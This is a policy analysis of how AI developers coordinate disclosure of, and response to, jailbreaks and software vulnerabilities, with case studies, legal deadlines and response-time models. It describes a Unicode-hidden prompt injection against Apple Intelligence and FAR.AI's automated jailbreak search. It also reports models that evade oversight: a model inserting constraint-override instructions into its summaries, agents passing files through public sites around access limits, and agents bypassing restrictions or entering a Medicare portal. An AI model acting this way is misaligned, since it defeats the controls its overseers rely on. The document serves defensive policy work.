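Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year from people whose identities it has checked. It would rate each jailbreak on a common scale, using outside specialists to judge the model's answers. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and could store shared data for training classifiers. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on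 how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model takes to fix.

Simultaneous notice improves on the Forum's arrangement because no developer could delay warning its competitors. The statistics would also fill a gap. The drawbacks are that the clearinghouse would hold a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, and that developers would pay for the bounties and help write the scale. The clearinghouse would need another source of money and the power to publish ratings that developers dispute.

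Much less is known about the US government's clearinghouse, which an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for. Anthropic promised in June to participate, but that doesn't mean the clearinghouse has begun work. Anthropic describes it as being for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which suggests that it covers software flaws and might not cover a jailbreak that yields instructions for a pathogen. Anthropic separately promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, but gave no deadline.

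Several channels could also end up with incompatible records. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026), Chris Gibson, who runs the umbrella body for response teams, recalls worrying when the European Union's cybersecurity agency started its own vulnerability database. He was relieved when the agency joined the CVE programme, and he wants AI companies to join too. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of a CVE number, so if the Forum, CERT/CC and the US government each list one under a different name, a developer may investigate it three times.

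### The PHP embargo

OpenAI has proposed a process for telling many organisations about a serious flaw. The process grew out of a case in ordinary software, in which an embargo held for two months and then broke down within a day.

PHP, a programming language, runs about 70% of websites whose language is known. Its maintainers had known about an underlying flaw since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit or fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the PHP Foundation's request. On 11 August one of its researchers found that the flaw was exploitable. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits another firm, Wiz, with independently discovering this vulnerability and a second one. An attacker could use either to run code on a server without a password.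 The repair required major changes to PHP's engine, and the maintainers planned to release it on 22 October, 72 days after the discovery.

The times below are in UTC. Most come from the PHP Foundation's account, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) (in Japanese).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to spread online |
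| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project issues an advance notice and moves the release to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases products containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patches |

The first entry comes from InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whoever tried to exploit the flaws may have learned of them from an insider or found them independently.

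One of the first leaks was an honest mistake by a consultant who posted the CVE numbers on Hacker News to warn other PHP users. He later said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same (Tom's Hardware, *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*). Within hours, a researcher posted what he claimed were full details and two working exploits, though iTnews could not confirm that the exploits worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026).

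Chainguard, like other distributors, received the patch early so that its customers could update at the agreed time, but it released its compiled fix before then. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could compare that fix with the old version while everyone else was still waiting for a patch. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, cited reports of exploits and pointed out that he had released the fix to everyone, not just to customers. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports are unconvincing. Amazon's record partly supports Lorenc, but he could have urged the PHP project to release at once, which would have protected far more people.

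In *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, Krazit (2026) considers the earlier work in some ways a model of how researchers and AI companies can cooperate. By the end, many site owners had taken their sites offline to be safe while they waited for the patches.

### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* sets out its five stages:

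1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also have advanced AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, and a security firm might write a filter for malicious traffic.
3. Government agencies join. In the PHP case they included CISA and the White House's Super Intelligence Force.
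4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the participants publish guidance and help operators install it.

An organisation that wants early notice would have to pass three tests, which concern its role in protecting others, the time it needs to prepare, and its ability to keep sensitive details safe. OpenAI wants similar organisations to face the same tests, and would leave the final decision to the maintainers. Each recipient would get only the information its role requires, which could range from signs of an attack to look for in its logs to a working exploit. The participants would reconsider the timetable if attackers used the flaw, if details leaked, if a public patch revealed too much, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk.

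This proposal covers software flaws, and OpenAI is still asking for advice on how long secrecy should last and how to weigh wide notice against the risk of leaks. But the three tests carry over quite well to the pathogen jailbreak. A competing developer protects millions of users, may need weeks to retrain a classifier, and already handles dangerous material, so it should hear early. The biology tutoring firm would usually fail the first test because the repair happens upstream. The hardest case is a developer that never answers its safety email, because it may do badly on the third test, but its users could get the same dangerous answers from its model.

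When a jailbreak affects several companies, no single group of maintainers can make the final decision about disclosure, because each developer controls only its own model. Another organization, such as CERT/CC or the proposed clearinghouse, would have to choose the recipients and the publication date.

### Early notice and leaks

Each additional recipient can prepare in advance, but can also leak. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the probability of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients (1 − 0.99^10) and about 63% with a hundred. These figures are invented, and the PHP case suggests that counting only official recipients misses some of the people who could leak. The consultant wasn't an official recipient and heard the news through a chain of at least two other people, somewhere along which the embargo stopped being mentioned.

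Better labelling might prevent some leaks of this kind. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, lets maintainers discuss a vulnerability privately. But the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that GitHub's advisories have no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the reporter have to agree on the date in conversation. A label on every message might have stopped the consultant, though it would not have stopped Calif's accidental video or Chainguard's deliberate release.

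Telling recipients very little is not reliably safe either. The first posts contained only the CVE numbers and a few general claims, some of them wrong. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits. Australia's signals intelligence agency and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, faced the same difficulty when they issued alerts before the patch was released. The news was already out, so the alerts probably did more good than harm.

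Jailbreaks change this calculation in two ways. First, a leak would be worse. A security firm can often write a traffic filter from a partial description, but a developer can't properly test its model without the prompts, which are the whole attack. Second, each developer can repair its hosted model as soon as the repair is ready without exposing the others much, because the repair stays on the developer's servers and attackers can't download it to compare with the old version. However, someone already using the jailbreak would notice that it had stopped working and might try it on other developers' models.

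For the pathogen jailbreak, it seems best to send the full prompts quickly to the few developers whose models are probably affected, and to tell governments how severe it is and which developers have fixed it. Companies that build on the models need to be told only if they have to change something. More companies need to be told about a prompt injection that affects thousands of email assistants, because each company that runs one may have to remove a permission or add an approval step.

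### OpenAI's rules for reporting to others

OpenAI also has a policy, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for flaws that its staff or its AI systems find in other organisations' software. A security engineer reviews every report before it goes out, including those an AI system produced. OpenAI reports flaws to the vendor privately and usually publishes only if the vendor agrees. It may publish, or inform CISA or another national body, without that agreement in some cases, such as when attackers are using the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond or isn't working diligently on a fix.

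The policy sets no publication deadline because, according to OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), AI will find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to repair properly. That is plausible, and PHP is an example. But before Project Zero set its deadline, Google's researchers had left the timing to vendors for years, and many fixes took over six months. A slow vendor has less reason to hurry when the only limit is OpenAI's opinion of how diligently the vendor is working.

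The policy covers open-source and commercial software and doesn't mention weaknesses in other developers' models. If OpenAI's testers found a jailbreak that also worked on Claude, they could report it under the Forum's agreement, but no published rule would require them to.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a scheme for incidents in which its own models misbehave. According to Rai, each case an employee flags goes through one of several review tracks, depending on its complexity. The resulting reports will cover unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight, and failures of safety measures. In one early example, a research model put instructions to disregard normal constraints into its task summaries. In another, agents that couldn't open each other's files exchanged them through public file-hosting sites.

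These reports give an outside attacker little help, and they are useful even before OpenAI has a remedy because other developers can search their own logs for the same behaviour. OpenAI warns that individual cases don't show how often such behaviour happens. It eventually wants to share serious incidents with the US government, but has not decided how. The scheme sets no deadline for warning a victim, which was the problem when Services Australia waited 84 days.

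### Legal deadlines

So far, all of these arrangements are voluntary, but some laws require notice. The table shows the main ones for developers of advanced models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the others already apply.

| Rule | Report goes to | Trigger | Deadline | Does an unexploited vulnerability count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | No |
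| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Same | Same | First report in 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Flaw that attackers are using, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | No |
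| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | State office overseeing AI developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |

Developers can choose whether to sign the code of practice, but following it is a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's separate deadlines for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, don't apply to a general-purpose model as such.

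None of these rules would require a developer to tell anyone about the researcher's jailbreak. Even if someone else had used it to get instructions for a pathogen, the AI Act would probably not require a report until the misuse had led to serious harm. California's similar definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

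California's law does require developers to report one kind of incident even if nobody is injured. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify under this wording. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during a test of hacking ability, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived the company and whether the test was designed to provoke what they did.

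The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making a vulnerability reportable in itself, because manufacturers must report a flaw that attackers are using, however little damage they have done. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. A prompt injection that steals data through an assistant installed on people's computers could well qualify. A jailbreak is less clearly covered, since the attacker is a customer using their own account. Because the Act covers products, a chatbot that exists only as a website may fall outside it.

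Lawmakers could extend these duties to severe vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet. Governments could then check whether other developers had the same problem before anyone was hurt. But agencies would accumulate descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses, which thieves or the agencies' own hackers might use. Security experts raised this objection in a 2023 open letter against the draft Cyber Resilience Act, which covered only flaws already under attack. For jailbreaks, a narrower duty could avoid much of the danger. The developer would report that a severe jailbreak exists, which other models it is known to work on, and when it was blocked. It would keep the prompts to itself unless another developer needed them for testing.

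## How fast a response has to be

The deadlines in these laws are for notifying an authority, so a developer still has to decide how quickly to block a jailbreak like the researcher's. That depends on how soon someone else could find it and how long they would need to do harm with it.

### The exposure window

Response time runs from the first sign of a vulnerability until every affected deployment has a working mitigation. It has four stages. Detection ends when someone at the developer notices the problem, triage when staff have confirmed and rated it, repair when they have a working mitigation, and rollout when every affected copy of the product has it. After OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, detection alone took at least 44 days. When a researcher emails a developer about a jailbreak, detection ends as soon as someone reads the email.

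AI developers publish few dates for these stages, so React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, is a better example. In December 2025, two researchers reported flaws in it, one that could crash a server and one that could reveal parts of a site's source code (React, 2025).

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 December | The researchers report the flaws | Detection ends |
| 6 December | The React team confirms both | Triage ends |
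| 7 December | The team writes first fixes and starts checking them | Repair |
| 8 December | The team notifies affected hosting companies | Repair |
| 11 December | The team publishes the patches | Rollout begins |

Rollout then depended on thousands of site owners, who each had to install the patches.

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a vulnerability and no mitigation is in place. It is usually shorter than the response time, because attackers also need time to find and exploit the flaw. If everyone has the fix after eight days, the window lasts seven days when attackers need one day, and there is no window when they need ten.

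Attackers acted very quickly on React2Shell, a more serious flaw in the same toolkit. Davidson, who found the flaw, reported it on 29 November, and the patch was released on 3 December (*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025). A genuine exploit was public about 30 hours after the patch, but Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes attempts to use the flaw within hours of the announcement. A site owner who waited three days to install the patch left the site open to attack for most of that time.

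Hosting companies shortened the time that many of their customers were exposed. According to CyberScoop, Vercel and other hosts had protections in place before the React team announced the flaw. Vercel's staff then worked around the clock for at least two weeks because attackers kept trying to get past the defences.

A jailbreak needs no further engineering, so attackers can use it as soon as they learn the technique. If only the researcher knows it, attackers can't use it while the developer works on a repair, but the developer can't be sure of that and has to act as if they can. Unlike React's makers, the developer can protect everyone who uses the model on its servers by making the repair there, without anybody having to install anything.

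### How often a jailbreak is open

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people discover an average of two serious jailbreaks of a model a month, at random times, and that each stays open for 15 days. The average number open at any moment is the discovery rate times how long each stays open, or 2 per month × 0.5 months = 1.

That average covers some days with no open jailbreak and others with several. If the discoveries are independent, the probability that none is open is e^(−average) = e^(−1), or 37%, so at least one is open 63% of the time. If the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day, the average falls to 2 × 1/30 = 0.067, and at least one is open only about 6% of the time.

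Small improvements don't help a slow developer much. Cutting the response time from 45 days to 30 lowers the share of time with an open jailbreak from 95% to 86%, so an attacker who looks on a random day will still usually find one. Halving the number of jailbreaks has the same effect as halving the time each stays open, so by this measure a developer can choose between stronger safeguards and a faster team.

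Real discoveries probably come in clusters, for instance when many people test a new model in its first week. The jailbreaks would then overlap more, which would make the quiet periods longer and the bad periods worse. The calculation also leaves out what an attacker does with the time, and someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen can get it in the first hour.

### When reports wait in a queue

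A team's normal response time may not hold when reports flood in. Suppose a triage team can clear ten reports a day. In the simplest queue model, reports arrive at random, take varying amounts of time to handle, and get attention one at a time in order of arrival. The average time from arrival to completion, in days, is:

1 ÷ (reports the team can clear per day − reports that arrive per day)

With eight arrivals a day, a report takes 1 ÷ (10 − 8) = 0.5 days. With 9.5, it takes 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5) = 2 days. This 19% increase in workload quadruples the delay because a team that is almost always busy has little slack to catch up after a bad day. At 9.9 arrivals a day, a report takes ten days, and at ten or more, the backlog keeps growing.

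If the longer queue raises the total repair time from one day to three, the model in the earlier example has an open jailbreak 18% of the time instead of 6%, even though the engineers work as fast as before.

Handling severe reports first avoids most of this delay. If one report in twenty is severe and staff drop everything else for it, a severe report takes about two and a half hours on average, even when 9.5 reports arrive a day. But staff have to recognise a severe report at a glance, which is hard if it lacks the steps to reproduce the jailbreak or any evidence of what the model answered.

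### Working back from the harm

A developer can also work out how fast it must respond by starting from the harm it wants to prevent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for an imaginary company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, for example with a pathogen. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk below a stated threshold. In this example, the novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a project counts as an attempt only if it takes more than two weeks of the novice's time.

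The company first pays a red team, people who attack its safeguards on its behalf, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how much time they spend on getting past the safeguards. Suppose a novice needs answers to 300 questions and can make use of ten a day, so that the work takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If the safeguards cost another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 90 days as they would otherwise have had after 30. Many people will have given up by then. Specialists estimate how long people persist, and the company combines everything as follows:

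annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the risk the model adds.

Clymer and colleagues then simulate a universal jailbreak that makes all the safeguards useless on one particular day. Attempts begin at random times, and risk rises gradually because people who are partway through an attempt still have a lot of work to do. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The company has committed to correcting any dangerous deployment within one month of seeing the risk approach the threshold, so it has about two months to notice the increase.

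The month is a worst-case limit, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is arbitrary. Their imaginary company retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If that and other repairs fail, it restricts access to the model, so it only needs to be sure that it can and will do this within the month, even if it hasn't found a repair. Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills before release to test whether staff can meet the deadline.

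The simulation depends on some doubtful assumptions. One is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, although a widely reported jailbreak would probably attract more. Another is that novices gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day. That is reasonable for someone who learns what to ask next only when an experiment fails, but a better-organised person could collect several hundred answers in one night and work from them for months, so a fix the next morning would come too late. Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with very uncertain parameters.

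The method also doesn't work when harm follows quickly. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle such threats. Prompt injection often causes harm this quickly, since an assistant can forward a mailbox in seconds. No response team can act in time to protect the first victim, so the developer has to limit in advance what the assistant may do.

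### The dispute over 90 days

The 90-day deadline in ordinary software is based on a similar estimate of how long attackers need. The dispute over that deadline matters for AI models because researchers may apply the same deadlines to jailbreaks and some companies' response teams handle both software flaws and jailbreaks.

According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand thinks the deadline rests on four outdated assumptions: that the person who reports a bug is probably the only one who knows about it, that anyone else who finds it will take their time, that the vendor has a head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

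His evidence is three cases from spring 2026. In April he reported a flaw that let people buy things from an online shop for nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Later, with a language model's help, he turned a set of React patches into a working exploit in 30 minutes. In the third case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim and distributors of the Linux operating system had agreed on a five-day embargo for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, outsiders who had found the same kind of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

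One person picked these cases to make a point. The shop's flaw was easy to find, and the 30-minute exploit could only crash a server. But larger organisations with more data have reached similar conclusions. In November 2026 Project Zero abandoned the rule it had followed since 2021, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Three days later Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the flaws its models find in other organisations' software. The table compares Project Zero's new rules with those in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

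| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline now | 90 days | 90 days |
| Future deadline | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others |
| Full technical details | At the deadline, whether or not a patch exists | Usually 30 days after a patch |
| Extensions | Rare, for hardware | 14 days if the vendor is making progress |
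| Role of severity | None | Sets the deadline |

Both organisations argue that if one AI system can find a flaw, another can too. If so, a long embargo mainly keeps the flaw from users. Some maintainers of open-source software have drawn a more radical conclusion. Walton (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes Jeremy Stanley, who is tempted to assume that others can easily find any bug found with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such bugs. Stanley also worries that people who use AI services to write fixes may leak embargoed details into the services' training data.

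The two organisations disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing details of the flaw. Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait because it now assumes attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. It also thinks the wait gave users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, but has cut the period from 45 days to 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Project Zero is probably right about skilled attackers. Waiting could still hold back people who can't analyse a patch themselves, though there are fewer of them now that a language model can help.

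When a developer fixes a jailbreak on its own servers, attackers have no patch to study, so this argument doesn't apply. The argument about rediscovery still applies, perhaps more strongly, because finding a jailbreak often takes less expertise than finding a flaw in an operating system.

They also disagree about severity. Project Zero argues that severity affects only the harm a flaw can do, not the chance that attackers will find it. That is true, but expected harm depends on both, so a vendor that can't fix everything at once should start with the worst flaws. Project Zero can ignore severity more safely than most, because it reports only flaws with a substantial impact. Jailbreaks range from making a model swear to getting its help with pathogens, so a single deadline for all of them would make little sense.

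### The shortage of people to write fixes

The main objection to shorter deadlines is that vendors and maintainers can't write fixes any faster. Anthropic's own figures support this objection. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), an archive of security mailing lists, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
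| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Difference | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At those rates a single queue would keep growing, but the reports went to 680 projects, some of which may be keeping up while others are overwhelmed.

The difference overstates the work left to do. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those may be false alarms. Maintainers also decide not to fix some real bugs, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Many of the flaws were also new in May. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* gives two weeks as the average time to fix a serious flaw, but that early in the programme, the average may have covered mostly the easy cases.

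Outsiders can't fully check these figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches in the spring strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. The company's dashboard now lists a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets people verify later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details, but not how many flaws remain unpatched. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered some totals in November after discovering that many reports duplicated its other findings.

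Anthropic has a backlog too. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers through this process. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, examined the published findings and found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

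Several maintainers asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly, according to Aspen Digital. Shorter deadlines put more pressure on the same people. The researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose unfixed bugs to attackers, and that they might have to fix the bugs it reports before more severe ones reported by others. Some might stop trying altogether, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Project Zero responded by phasing in the 30-day limit over more than a year.

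A deadline works when a vendor has enough engineers but prefers to assign them to other work. Project Zero's record since 2015 suggests that this was often the problem at large companies. A deadline doesn't help a volunteer maintainer who has no more time to give. Anthropic tries to help by including a proposed patch with a report when it can, and by agreeing on a pace with projects that receive many reports. But while it holds back a report to spare a maintainer, an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw.

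Even a quick patch helps only people who install it. Aspen Digital cites a tracker that puts the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks at under a day, though the tracker presumably covers only flaws that somebody attacks. But the median time to fully resolve flaws on CISA's list of those already under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. For many organisations, then, most of the exposure comes after the vendor has released a patch.

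The large AI developers are more like Google's usual targets than like volunteers. They have money and engineers, and they control the rollout of fixes on their own servers, so a shortage of staff is a weaker excuse for leaving a severe jailbreak open. It may be a fair excuse for a small company that builds on someone else's model.

### How long AI developers have taken

Few public records give both the date a vulnerability in an AI product was reported and the date it was fixed. Of the three AI cases in the table, only Apple's comes close to having both. The last two rows cover ordinary software, for comparison.

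| Product and flaw | First known date | Repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, prompt injection | Reported 15 October 2025 | In iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, out by mid-April 2026 | Up to six months |
| Claude Fable 5, "fix this code" | Government order, 12 June 2026 | New classifier, by 30 June 2026 | Up to 18 days from the order |
| xAI's chatbot, universal jailbreak | Reported October 2025 | Unknown; the finder got only an automated reply | Unknown |
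| React2Shell | Reported 29 November 2025 | Patch, 3 December 2025 | 4 days |
| PHP | Found exploitable 11 August 2026 | Patch, 21 October 2026 | 71 days |

These cases illustrate why the time to repair can be misleading by itself. They became public for different reasons, so they don't show how quickly a typical AI developer responds.

In the Apple case, researchers at RSAC attacked the language model that runs on Apple's own devices. They wrote text that makes a model carry out an attacker's task, and hid it from Apple's filters with a Unicode character that reverses the direction of writing. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), a news digest, reports that the attack worked on 76 of 100 prompts. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and a million people were using vulnerable apps. Apple released its protections in a new version of its operating systems, which users had to install, as with ordinary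 software. RSAC saw no sign that attackers had used the method, so the long exposure window may have done no harm.

Fable 5, by contrast, took up to 18 days to repair, but Anthropic ended the exposure on the first day by switching the model off, which left users without access. A developer that can withdraw a product quickly can take longer to repair it, provided it is willing to inconvenience its customers.

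Announcing a flaw quickly can even enable attackers to start exploiting it. *Last Week in AI Security* reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, 20 hours after the public notice. Nobody had published an exploit, but the notice contained enough detail for attackers to write their own.

### Why tolerable times differ between models

FAR.AI's tests of four leading models suggest that a response time adequate for one model can be nearly useless for another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the testers broke known jailbreaks into basic building blocks and wrote software that recombined them automatically. They ran several hundred thousand prompts and calculated what an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5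 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For hacking alone, the cost for Grok was $24.

The two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had hundreds of reliable jailbreaks between them. Some of the building blocks were on public forums, where anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes. Even if Grok's developer blocked every reported jailbreak within a day, an attacker could find another for about $58. A novice with $30,000, the limit in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, could afford more than 500 such searches, so the model would almost always be exposed. To change that, the developer would first have to block whole classes of attack, and FAR.AI points out that other companies already use defences against every class that worked.

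On Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a working jailbreak is much scarcer, so blocking one quickly sets an attacker back more and is worth the expense. The $14,000 figure is still within the novice's budget, but it is only a lower bound for one automated method. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, and it estimates that a skilled person could find about ten times as many jailbreaks on some models. The prices also reflect how hard a jailbreak is to find with this software, and black-market prices may be quite different.

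A slow response is easier to tolerate on a model that can't do much damage. But when several models are equally capable, an attacker can use whichever one has an unblocked jailbreak. Suppose five developers each face two serious jailbreaks a month, all different, and block each in a day. At least one of the five models is vulnerable 28% of the time, compared with 6% for any one of them. If one developer takes 15 days, the figure rises to 72%. Even if the other four responded instantly, it would still be 63%, so they would achieve more by helping the slow developer than by speeding up their own responses.

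## Regular review checkpoints

A review checkpoint is a scheduled or triggered re-examination of a system's risks and safeguards that doesn't wait for a report. A response team starts work when someone sends in a report or a monitoring tool raises an alert, but some weaknesses produce neither. For example, OpenAI only learned that its agent had entered the Medicare portal because staff reviewed old records weeks later.

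### What a response team doesn't see

Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to use it has no reason to tell the developer, so the developer has to look for it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system and compared its findings with those from bounties on its biological classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic, which judged the result itself, declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. If the system found many jailbreaks that the participants had missed, a company that waits for reports is leaving many undiscovered.

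Safeguards can also weaken without anyone attacking them. An engineer may loosen a classifier after complaints about refusals, or a temporary exception for one customer may never end. Outsiders would notice either change only if they happened to test the affected behavior.

A model's capabilities can grow after release, even without retraining. A chatbot that gave a vague answer about a pathogen in March might give a usable one in September, after its developer connects it to a library of scientific papers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that better software around a model and new attack methods can make old safeguards inadequate even when the model stays the same.

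### Dates, events and thresholds

The simplest way to schedule reviews is at fixed intervals, such as every six months. A regular schedule is useful for slow changes, because the review happens even if nobody has noticed a change. Fixed dates also let outsiders see when a review is late.

Other reviews follow an event, such as a new model, a new tool or an incident. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after a model's training ends before using it to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Whether the wait helps depends on what staff test during those two weeks and whether a bad result would extend it.

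A company can also start a review when a measurement reaches a set level. Early policies relied on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. An early OpenAI framework required tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic allowed a fourfold increase between tests, which another post, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, considered potentially unsafe. It cited research in which the ability to learn from examples in the prompt fully emerged over a fivefold increase, and argued that something comparable could happen over a threefold increase or less.

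Reviews triggered by measured progress become more frequent when progress speeds up. An example in Anthropic's current policy supposes that effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, it doubles every 3.8 months and quadruples every 7.6. If progress were twice as fast, with compute growing 81-fold a year, fourfold growth would trigger a review every 3.8 months without anyone changing the rule, while calendar reviews set for every six months would stay at six months. But a trigger based on training would miss the chatbot that became more useful when its developer gave it a library.

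Thresholds based on what a model can do avoid that problem, but it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it now defines roughly as a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July.

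On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that it based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A document dated the day before had said that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*, an independent METR report also found that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research. Still, a trigger that depends on a forecast gives outsiders little to check, and a company under commercial pressure could easily have forecast something else.

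A developer needs scheduled, event-triggered and threshold-triggered reviews because each kind misses something. The schedule can set the longest gap between reviews, while events and thresholds trigger earlier ones.

### How long a flaw waits

If a flaw appears at a random time, the wait until the next review is, on average, half the interval between reviews. The models may improve in the meantime. If the length of task they can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) over *t* months.

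| Time between reviews | Average wait | Longest wait | Growth in task length between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 8 times |

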